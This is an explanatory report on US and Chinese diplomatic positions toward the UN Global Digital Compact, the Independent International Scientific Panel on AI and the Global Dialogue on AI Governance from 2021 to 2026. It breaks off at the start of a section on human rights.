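# US and Chinese positions on the UN Global Digital Compact and the international scientific panel on AI

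## What the Global Digital Compact, the AI panel and the AI dialogue are

The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is a non-binding agreement on digital technology and artificial intelligence that the member states of the United Nations adopted in September 2024. It commits them to set up two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states sit, founded both in August 2025, and the Panel presented its first findings at the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can make rules. The United States and China, home to the strongest AI developers, have disagreed about how much of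 AI governance belongs at the UN, and much of that disagreement has concerned these texts and bodies.

### From the 2021 reform agenda to the Advisory Body

In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, UN member states asked for ways to revive international cooperation. Secretary-General António Guterres responded in 2021 with *Our Common Agenda*, a reform program in which he proposed a Global Digital Compact, a new agenda for peace and talks on outer space. In 2022 he appointed the former Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill as his technology envoy to lead the work on the Compact, according to *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024), a report for the development news site Devex. The United Nations policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (2023) followed in May 2023 as the Secretary-General's contribution to the preparations.

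On 26 October 2023 Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) for twelve months to propose how the world should govern AI. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, and they served in a personal capacity. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Launches Advisory Board to Support AI Governance* noted at the time that their advice was meant to inform the negotiations on the Compact.

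The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists three Americans: Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group; Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation; and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study. The two Chinese members were Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, and no member came from a Chinese company. Some members from American companies are listed under other countries: James Manyika of Google, who co-chaired the group with Carme Artigas of Spain, under Zimbabwe; Mira Murati, then of OpenAI, under Albania; and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft under New Zealand.

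The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI briefed member states on its plans on 25 March 2024, and Lynch obtained the presentation. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), came out that September with seven recommendations, several of which had changed since the March briefing.

| Proposal | Briefing, March 2024 | Final report, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | A report every six months, with early warning of risks | A yearly report, quarterly digests on AI for development, and extra reports on new risks |
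| Governance forum | A high-level contact group, meeting once a year | A policy dialogue of governments and others, twice a year |
| Technical standards | A forum outside the UN | A standards exchange that keeps a register of definitions and standards |
| Capacity-building (help for poorer countries to obtain skills, infrastructure and technology) | An international public-private partnership | A network of UN-affiliated centers offering expertise, computing power and data |
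| Fund | $10 billion to start | A global fund taking money and in-kind gifts; the recommendation names no sum |
| Training data | No proposal reported | A global framework of principles and common standards |
| UN office | A small AI office in the UN Secretariat | The same, reporting to the Secretary-General |
| International agency | Premature | Not recommended for now |

In mid-2023 Guterres had floated an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The Advisory Body's terms of reference allowed it to design one, but it chose not to. Its members wrote that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments showed little interest in an expensive new organization. They also doubted the nuclear comparison, because nuclear programs depend on particular materials and facilities, many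 of them held by states, while the most powerful AI capabilities are spread across companies and countries.

But they named developments that could change their assessment, including AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". They also conceded that waiting for such a threat to appear may mean responding too late. The report was a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point.

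The Advisory Body based its case for working through the UN largely on how many countries other AI initiatives left out. It looked at seven initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and the declarations of the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. The United States and six other wealthy countries were party to all seven. China was not among them, and 118 countries were party to none. A forum open to every state therefore offered more to those 118 countries than to the United States.

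### What states agreed in the Compact

The Advisory Body's final report appeared on 19 September 2024, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). Heads of state and government adopted the Compact three days later at the Summit of the Future in New York, so the negotiators had worked mostly from earlier versions of the Advisory Body's ideas. Lynch found that a draft of the Compact dated 1 April already included a scientific panel and a fund, though the fund would start with $100 million rather than $10 billion.

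The Compact covers much more than AI, from internet access to data governance. Its two institutional commitments on AI are to establish the Panel within the UN and to begin the Dialogue there, with governments "and all relevant stakeholders" taking part. That phrase alludes to the multistakeholder model, in which companies, researchers and civil society help shape governance alongside governments. States left the size and working rules of both bodies to later talks. They created no fund, and asked the Secretary-General only for options for voluntary financing of AI capacity-building. In a February 2026 speech printed by the Daily Tribune (2026), Guterres was still calling for a Global Fund on AI, now with a target of $3 billion.

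The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* is Annex I of the Pact for the Future, a wider agreement on reforming international cooperation that the General Assembly adopted as resolution 79/1. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains that, under the UN Charter, the Assembly makes recommendations and its resolutions do not bind member states. Only the Security Council can pass resolutions with legal force. A government that ignores the Compact therefore breaks no law, but it does go back on a public commitment, which is why governments bargained hard over the wording.

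### Consensus, recorded votes and the Group of 77

The Assembly adopted the Compact by consensus, meaning without a vote, as it does with about four in five of its resolutions. Consensus shows only that no government objected strongly enough to force a vote. A state that dislikes parts of a text may let it through and then take the floor to explain its reservations.

A single formal objection blocks consensus, and delegations use that power to extract concessions. The United Nations' *Action Phase* explains that this power is limited where the rules allow voting, because if a government holds out too long, the majority may call a vote, win it, and withdraw the concessions it has offered. When a delegation asks for a recorded vote, the UN publishes each state's choice.

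The Assembly used both procedures on the morning of 26 August 2025. It adopted the AI resolution, which founded the Panel and the Dialogue, by consensus. At the same meeting, the United States called for a recorded vote on a routine text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. It lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States was willing to stand alone that day, but it let the AI resolution pass without a vote. This is evidence that it could tolerate the resolution, and weaker evidence that it wanted it.

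China often negotiates at the UN together with the Group of 77, a bloc dating from 1964 that now has 134 developing countries, according to the Maldives Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *International Organisations*. China does not regard itself as a member, according to the reference article *Group of 77*, but it supports the bloc financially, and the two issue joint statements as "the Group of 77 and China". In August 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for them, said that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations and that nobody should mistake this for a compromise on its priorities, above all capacity-building and a real say for developing countries. These joint statements express positions that Beijing shares with more than 130 governments, and they may be broader or vaguer than what China says in its own name.

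### The Panel under resolution 79/325

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the rules for the AI panel and the AI dialogue.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates, then recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He must weigh expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, geography and gender, and give "due consideration" to people whom member states nominate. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The Panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

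The Assembly limited the resolution, and the work of the Panel and the Dialogue, to "the non-military domain". A June UN General Assembly draft (2025) used that phrase in its opening lines to describe the Compact's commitments, while the final version applies it to the Panel and the Dialogue by name. Autonomous weapons and AI targeting therefore fall outside the Panel's remit, even if they are technically similar to civilian systems.

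Within the civilian field, the Panel synthesizes and analyzes existing research. It must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add briefs on particular themes. It could report, for example, that the evidence for some danger has grown stronger, or compare what studies have found about different safeguards, but it could not tell governments which safeguard to adopt. This formula resembles that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the Advisory Body had cited as a precedent. Governments approve the summaries of the climate reports line by line, but according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the AI Panel's findings need no approval from the UN. The AI Panel's co-chairs appear before the Assembly up to twice a year to report on the work and hear member states' views.

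The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. In February 2026 the Assembly voted to appoint the 40 members, despite American objections reported by the Inquirer. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information center in Washington, gives their term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. On 3 March the members elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

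The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists two people each from the United States, China and Germany, the maximum for any country, and no more than one from anywhere else. The Americans are Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota who works on AI for scientific discovery, and Martha Palmer, a computational linguist at the University of Colorado Boulder. The Chinese members are Haitao Song, whose official biography mentions technical work and policy-making, and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs Zhejiang Lab.

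As with the Advisory Body, members' nationalities often differ from the countries where they work. Members from Senegal, Latvia, Iran, and Saint Kitts and Nevis hold posts at American universities, and others work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. None of them represents the United States, but American institutions have more than two seats despite the limit of two members per nationality.

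### The Dialogue and its timetable

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN event. Each session has a plenary open to all participants, a high-level segment for governments, a presentation of the Panel's annual report, and thematic discussions. The Assembly set an agenda that includes safe and trustworthy AI, capacity gaps, human rights, human oversight, open-source models, and how to make different national approaches to governance work together. Two co-chairs, again one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary in their own name, so governments do not have to negotiate a closing text at an ordinary session.

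The AI dialogue held a launch meeting in New York on 25 September 2025 and its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva session, which the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired. The second session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly named the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as its co-chairs.

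The New York session matters more because its co-chairs must also hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

Both bodies are short of money for now. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and invited states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, on condition that the contributions are public. Gill's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with staff from the UN's telecommunication and education agencies. This is about as close as the UN has come to the AI office that the Advisory Body wanted. At the 2027 review, more than a year before the first Panel members finish their term, the Assembly may decide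 whether the two bodies' terms of reference continue.

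## The US position under Biden and Trump

The Biden and Trump administrations both opposed a central role for the UN in AI governance. Biden's diplomats argued mainly that new UN bodies would duplicate others' work. Trump's officials object on principle, arguing that authority over AI belongs to nations and that international control would stifle innovation and help governments that want to use AI for surveillance. They have also been more willing to break with other countries. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the members of the Panel, whose creation it had allowed six months earlier.

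### The confidential paper of 2024

In the spring of 2024, while governments were negotiating the Compact, the United States sent them a confidential paper on the Advisory Body's proposals. In the paper, which Lynch saw, US officials wrote that "any proposals for new processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms are premature". They argued that states should identify and agree on what existing UN agencies could not do about AI before creating anything new. On its face, this was an argument for waiting, and it left room for a new body later.

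The officials then argued that existing agencies already covered this work. The Food and Agriculture Organization could look at AI and food security, and the World Meteorological Organization at AI in weather forecasting. The UN's development, education and telecommunication agencies were working on capacity-building. A new discussion forum might duplicate the Internet Governance Forum and the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on technology and development that began in 2003. Chris Lu, the ambassador who oversaw the US negotiations, made the same point in public, though he also supported the Compact's aims of sustainable development and closing digital divides.

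Some UN agencies agreed with him. Diplomats told Lynch that the telecommunication agency (ITU) and UNESCO believed they were already doing what the Secretary-General's technology envoy proposed. Both had their own roles to protect, so their agreement is only modest support. Even if a weather agency and a food agency each study AI in their own field, no one may be assessing the technology as a whole, which is what the Advisory Body wanted a panel to do.

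The officials also objected that a panel "may find it difficult to achieve 'consensus' on the technical aspects of AI" and could therefore do more harm than good. This is a serious problem if scientists must agree before they publish, but less so if they may also report their disagreements. In September 2025, Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the Panel, gave the Security Council the example of the International AI Safety Report, in which more than 100 experts set out where scientists agree and where they differ (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025, automatic transcript).

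Finally, US officials wanted companies, scientists and civil society to take part in international talks on AI, and wrote that neither the talks nor any "ultimate actions" had to be centralized in the UN. Governments hold the votes at the UN, so moving decisions there strengthens them at the expense of everyone else. A coalition of civil society groups shared this worry, and warned that China and other authoritarian states were using the Compact to undo the multistakeholder model. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Lynch that he also saw functions being concentrated in the Secretary-General's office, although he praised the draft's many references to human rights.

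### The American resolution of March 2024

Weeks before Lynch reported on the paper, the General Assembly adopted a US-drafted resolution on AI. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it and promised to work toward "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, narrow the technical divide between and within countries, uphold human rights standards and encourage private innovation. The State Department called the text a foundation for "existing and future UN initiatives".

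That phrase is hard to reconcile with a paper that found every new initiative premature, and US officials seem to have expected the objection. They wrote that the resolution "should not be misconstrued as identifying gaps" or as a call for new UN agencies. They accepted that the UN had a "unique role" in building consensus on AI policy, but not that it should be central to the work. On this view, all states should endorse common principles in the Assembly, and existing agencies, governments and companies should then apply them. The position is coherent, and it also suited the United States, which already belonged to every non-UN initiative the Advisory Body had surveyed.

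In September 2024 the United States allowed the Compact to be adopted by consensus. The text included both the Panel and the Dialogue but no longer included the fund, which the United States had also called premature.

### The AI Action Plan and the consensus of August 2025

Trump returned to office in January 2025. The next month his administration declined to sign the non-binding declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation". In July it published *America's AI Action Plan*. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the administration complained in the plan that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". It also saw growing Chinese Communist Party influence in them, and made countering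 Chinese influence in international governance bodies one of its policy actions.

To counter China in international organizations, the United States has to take part in their negotiations. Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist writing in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, welcomed the aim but doubted that Washington could carry it out, because the State Department faced deep staff cuts in the offices that knew these organizations best. Her colleague Trisha Ray thought the White House undervalued the United States' long-standing power to keep subjects off the agenda.

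For a few weeks, the Trump administration worked within the UN process. When the General Assembly established the Panel and the Dialogue on 26 August 2025, the US delegate thanked Costa Rica and Spain for steering the text to consensus, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025). The delegate then rejected any "undue influence" by global bodies over AI governance, warned that overregulation invites censorship, and stated how the United States interpreted the Panel and the Dialogue.

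The United States saw the Panel as a non-binding, independent scientific process and the Dialogue as a place for open and frank discussion. It thought it unnecessary, even harmful, for governments to negotiate areas of common understanding there. This reservation matters in practice because the co-chairs of the New York session in May 2027 must hold such negotiations. The delegate also dissociated the United States from (formally declined to support) the resolution's references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. The administration regards these goals as "soft global governance". Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution that morning.

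### From the Security Council to the vote of February 2026

The US tone hardened within a month. On 24 September Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives that wording. The UN's transcript and its press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, both have "centralized control in global governance", which would be an objection only to central control. Kratsios later made the broader objection explicit in New Delhi, where he said that the administration rejects global governance of AI outright.

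He said that if AI spreads widely and responsibly, people will become more productive and science will advance faster. He trusted free citizens, prudent statesmen and sovereign nations to bring this about, rather than "bureaucratic management". He argued that broad regulation encourages centralization and raises the danger that somebody will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". His reasoning seems to be that heavy rules leave fewer developers and give officials more control over those that remain, which makes censorship easier for a government that wants it.

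Kratsios accepted that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence, destabilize relations between states and reinforce political control. But he dismissed "so-called existential risk", along with social equity and "climate catastrophism", as an ideological fixation. Bengio had just told the same meeting that scientists do not know how to build AI that will always follow instructions, and that humans could lose control of it irreversibly. Much of the argument for a global response rests on that danger, but Kratsios did not answer Bengio's technical point. The next day the United States stayed away from the launch of the Dialogue, as CSIS noted, while Microsoft and Meta took part.

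On 12 February 2026 the Assembly met to appoint the Panel's 40 members, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative said that, "with sovereignty in mind", the United States strongly objected to the Panel "as currently constituted". She called both the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). She argued that the UN should return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and leave alone technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

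AP (2026) identified the speaker as Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, and reported two more of her arguments. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, because such regimes wanted to impose "controlled surveillance societies". She also objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. Guterres replied that three UN offices had reviewed the candidates, but he did not explain why they preferred these 40.

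The Panel appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained; Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to a Russian expert on the list. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor. Argentina, which had dissociated itself from the founding resolution, neither opposed the list nor abstained. Some 72 member states did not vote, so the total slightly overstates active support, but it does not suggest a hidden bloc behind Washington. The United States is unlikely to have expected to win, but the vote put its objection on the public record and meant that the Panel's members were not appointed by consensus.

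### New Delhi, Geneva and New York

Eight days later Kratsios led the American delegation at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, he named the UN Dialogue as one of too many forums that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". He also argued to his hosts and other developing countries that a focus on safety and speculative risks protects the companies that already dominate and "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". This is probably the American argument with the widest appeal at the UN, where many governments want access to AI more urgently than protection from it.

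This description of the Dialogue was one-sided. Only the launch meeting had taken place by then, and Klare reports that many delegates there spoke of economic growth, new medicines and new energy sources as well as misinformation and threats to human rights.

The United States attended the Dialogue's first full session in Geneva in July 2026 at working level, five months after calling the Dialogue an overreach. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Attending was consistent with the US position of August 2025 that discussion is acceptable.

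In his General Assembly speech on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said that the United States would watch the technology through its Department of Justice and lead "safely and responsibly", as paraphrased in Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all". It contrasts the speech with the plans of two American company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who were due to brief the Security Council the next day. OpenAI said Altman would stress international cooperation.

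Kratsios represented the US government at that Council meeting. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes his warning that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This was milder than Trump's speech because Kratsios assumed the dialogue would continue.

The administration does accept some oversight at home. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 that sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release, and rules out mandatory licensing. Trump has also written that his administration has "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The best case for his position is that the most advanced American developers are already subject to American law, and that a national government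 can act on a new danger without first persuading 192 others. The weakness of this argument is that people in those other countries also bear the risks but cannot vote in US elections.

### What changed after Biden

Until 2025, administrations of both parties worked through international agreements on AI while keeping the UN out of a central role. CSIS points out that Trump's first administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Biden's added the Bletchley Declaration, the UN resolution and a Council of Europe treaty on AI. Since 2025, the United States has continued to keep the UN out of a central role but has abandoned much of its work through international agreements.

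The US also changed its advice to the UN. Biden's diplomats wanted existing UN agencies to do more on AI, which offered developing countries something within the UN system. Lovelace wanted the UN to return to its core missions.

On human rights, the two administrations differ partly in vocabulary. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, the United States warned against using the technology to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Trump's officials still warn of censorship and surveillance, and Lovelace listed human rights among the UN's proper tasks. But they speak of liberty and sovereignty, whereas Biden's diplomats wrote UN human rights standards into a resolution. They also now count international regulators among the possible censors.

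The United States has clearly lost support from other countries. Its own text on AI had more than 120 co-sponsors in March 2024, but only one other country joined its objection in February 2026.

### Exports and partner agreements

Washington's alternative to UN governance is to have other countries adopt American AI. A July 2025 executive order promotes AI exports, with the stated goal of spreading American technologies, standards and governance models together. Kratsios told the Security Council that the government would support "full-stack" packages, which bundle the layers of technology a country needs to run AI, and that allies and trade partners could use them to build "sovereign AI ecosystems". If enough countries buy them, American practice becomes the working standard without a negotiated treaty. Thibaut objected that such packages create dependence on American suppliers, which is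 hard to reconcile with the word "sovereign". She added that China has long sold similar bundles and backs them with financing, training and patient diplomacy.

The second part consists of agreements among chosen partners. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that it had 24 signatories, including the EU, Germany and Argentina, by the end of its second summit in June 2026. At that summit, the United States and 34 other nations also signed a joint statement in favor of a pro-growth approach to AI. The department plans to fund the initiative through three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a pilot project in Panama's ports and customs to speed up shipments of chips and minerals.

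Pax Silica deals with trade and supply, and has no counterpart to the Panel's scientific assessments. Its members do not seem to regard it as a replacement for the UN bodies. Costa Rica, which had helped steer those bodies' founding resolution through the Assembly, joined Pax Silica in June 2026. El Salvador joined the same month, less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue in Geneva.

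## The Chinese position and the UN as main channel

China wants governments to settle the principles of AI governance at the UN, where every state has a seat. Its diplomats argue from sovereign equality, the rule in the UN Charter that all states have the same legal standing. They add that poorer countries need technology and training before they can benefit much from a seat, and that no country should block another's access to AI. China has argued this consistently since 2024, though it gave up much of its preferred wording to get a resolution through the General Assembly. In July 2026 it founded its own AI organization outside the UN.

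Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in September 2026 that AI is the common wealth of humanity and must not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). This concern is reasonable. In its first report, the Panel found that about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and about 15% is in China, as Tanner and colleagues report. People everywhere will use the resulting systems and suffer from their failures. If only the producers and their allies write the rules, everyone else will probably have to live with them. The same figures also show that China has far more of this computing power than the countries it says it speaks for.

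### What "main channel" asks for

Premier Li Qiang presented the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan. In the eleventh of the Chinese plan's thirteen points, China calls on all parties to take the UN "as the main channel", carry out the Compact, and get the Panel and the Dialogue working early. It wants a multilateral system that respects national sovereignty and differences in development.

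China's plan would give the UN less power than the American warnings about "centralized control" suggest. It does not propose a UN regulator, inspections or binding rules. Governments would agree on principles at the UN, and each would presumably apply them through its own laws. The plan's emphasis on sovereignty also limits the UN, because a government that rejects interference in its internal affairs is unlikely to admit UN inspectors to its data centers.

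China treats the UN as its main channel, but not its only one. For technical standards, it supports the UN's telecommunication agency (ITU) and two bodies outside the UN, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. On safety, it proposes grading AI systems by risk, testing them, and sharing information about threats, but does not say which institution should do this.

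China's approach would give companies and civil society a smaller role than the multistakeholder model does. Mok (2025) argues in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* that China has tried for decades to bring internet governance under state control and now sees a chance to do so with AI, leaving companies and civil society "little to no say". That is somewhat too strong, because China does give industry a role in writing standards, and one point of the plan is about "multi-stakeholder" governance. But under that point, China mostly invites companies and researchers to exchange experience and stay in contact.

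### The amendments to the Compact

In the spring of 2024, China had tried to write a more combative version of this position into the Compact. *At UN, China seeks greater state control over internet* (Lynch, 2024) draws on internal negotiating documents, including a 76-page compilation of governments' amendments.

China proposed that states recognize economic development as the "primary and basic human right". It also wanted them to promise not to politicize human rights, and not to use the protection of rights online as an excuse to interfere in other countries' affairs or challenge their courts.

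Another amendment urged governments to "urgently eliminate and prevent" online crime and "other misbehaviors", including spreading information "that endangers national security" and promoting terrorism, separatism or extremism. Each government would in effect decide what endangers its security. Lynch notes that China has used similar language to justify mass abuses against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

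China also asked states to stop "abusing unilateral coercive measures", the UN term that critics of sanctions use for economic restrictions one state imposes on another without UN authority. The main target was the US ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China. China argued that such measures systematically violate human rights because they hold back other countries' digital economies and livelihoods.

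China also wanted to delete a planned UN advisory service that would give governments practical guidance on technology and human rights. Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Syria proposed the same, as did Japan, a US ally that doubted the need for new institutions. The United States was open to the service. Opposition to it is therefore weak evidence of hostility to human rights, and China's amendments on online content and non-interference are stronger evidence.

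In May, the two diplomats who were steering the negotiations circulated a new draft of the Compact without many of the Chinese amendments.

### The capacity-building resolution of July 2024

Meanwhile, China was circulating its own General Assembly resolution on AI, a rival to the American resolution of March. US and European delegations called the draft "unbalanced" because it left out human rights, and the United States said it would oppose any language challenging its right to impose sanctions. Other delegations resented both powers for prejudging the wider talks on the Compact. China assured them that its text would complement those talks.

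China had hoped the UN General Assembly would vote in May on *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 July, without a vote and after heavy changes to the text.

| Subject | China's draft, May 2024 (from Lynch) | Adopted text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | "Sovereign equality" and "non-interference in internal affairs" should apply to AI; companies should respect other states' sovereignty and laws | Neither phrase; help should fit each country's needs, policies and priorities |
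| Sanctions | "Deep concern" about unilateral coercive measures, and a call to avoid trade and financial measures that hinder AI | Concern about actions "inconsistent with international law"; a call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" |
| Human rights | Not mentioned | Respect for human rights, in the preamble and two numbered paragraphs |
| Role of the UN | Central in shaping a framework for AI capacity-building | "Important" in AI capacity-building; central in development cooperation generally |
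| Open-source AI | States should scale up its use and share technology | States should weigh benefits and risks when scaling it up |
| Money and technology | Wealthy countries should invest more in poorer countries' digital technology | More finance and assistance; technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" |

China kept AI capacity-building as the subject of the resolution, but most of the political content it wanted was removed. The passage on international law allows China to maintain that US export controls are unlawful and the United States to maintain that they are not. States also asked the Secretary-General to report on the obstacles that developing countries face in AI capacity-building, which kept China's preferred subject on the agenda.

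More than 140 countries sponsored the resolution, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, compared with more than 120 for the American one. Fu thanked the United States for its "positive role", then criticized a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. With that many sponsors, China might well have won a vote on a tougher text, but it seems to have valued a consensus that included the United States more than its language on sovereignty and sanctions.

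In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, Basu (2026) says the resolution links AI to national sovereignty. That description fits the draft better than the adopted text, which does not contain the word "sovereignty". He also notes that China and Zambia now lead a "Group of Friends" at the UN that holds seminars and other events on AI capacity-building.

### Chinese statements, 2025 to 2026

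China did not have to negotiate the wording of its July 2025 Action Plan, and it brought back some of the demands it had lost in earlier negotiations. It called for respect for sovereignty, fewer "technology barriers" and open sharing of technical documentation. The plan covers privacy, algorithmic bias and the interests of women and children, but does not use the term "human rights".

That September, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that China opposed "unilateralism and protectionism", "high fences around a small yard" and "artificially imposed technological barriers". CSIS reads these phrases as a clear reference to US export controls. Ma wanted countries to develop norms and standards by international consensus. China also warned at the UN that AI governance might become "a game of the club of wealthy nations".

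In February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members, the Chinese representative asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development, according to the United Nations. Since the Panel has one main report a year and little money, more work on capacity-building would probably leave less room to cover the dangers of advanced systems. Many governments seem to share China's priority. Consultations before the Geneva session of the Dialogue drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

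At the Geneva session in July, Ambassador Jia Guide used the term "digital sovereignty", which people often associate with state control of the internet. He defined it as each country's right to choose AI products without being "coerced into taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). That definition is more attractive to a government comparing American and Chinese suppliers. It also responds to the American export program, through which the US promises such governments "sovereign AI ecosystems".

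Fu extended the argument in September 2026, telling the Security Council that exclusive "small circles" in technology would split standards and make systems incompatible, endangering global security. He also called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation against AI risks, and for humans to keep the final decision over military uses. China's position thus includes safety, although Beijing usually pairs it with development.

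The joint statements of the Group of 77 and China are narrower than China's own. In September 2025, Iraq spoke for the bloc about gaps in infrastructure, technical capacity and skills. In February 2026, Uruguay asked on its behalf for frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries" and regretted that the United States had called a vote. China's own diplomats made the attacks on technological barriers and small circles. More than 130 governments support China on capacity-building, but their joint statements do not show that they share its views on online content or its dispute with the United States.

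### Why Beijing prefers the UN

Outside analysts mostly attribute the Chinese position to China's interests. Fernando Marani of New York University's Center for International Cooperation told Lynch that China believes the present system gives power to the global North and sees the UN as a way to balance it. CSIS thinks the Communist Party wants to blunt American leadership in AI and gain soft power while the United States withdraws. Basu calls the UN a body that China "increasingly believes it can control". The 2024 resolution is good evidence of Chinese influence, since China assembled 140 sponsors, but it is evidence against control because China still had to rewrite the text.

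Relief from export controls is the best-documented motive, because Chinese diplomats raise the subject themselves in the amendments, the draft resolution and the speeches of 2025 and 2026. The Assembly cannot lift American controls. At most, it can make them harder to defend diplomatically by helping China present them as harming poor countries as well as Chinese companies.

China also gains standing among developing countries. Marani called its language on technology gaps "music to the ears of the global south", and Mok described the Action Plan as a charm offensive. In May 2026, Basu judged that China had won only limited loyalty, since many countries use Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars without adopting China's views on state control. He also wrote that they had not backed its proposed institutions, but dozens of countries have since signed up to one of them.

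The case for a universal forum is not wrong just because China would benefit from one. A country can benefit from an arrangement that is also fairer to others, as the United States did when it defended an open internet on which its companies prospered.

### The dispute over human rights

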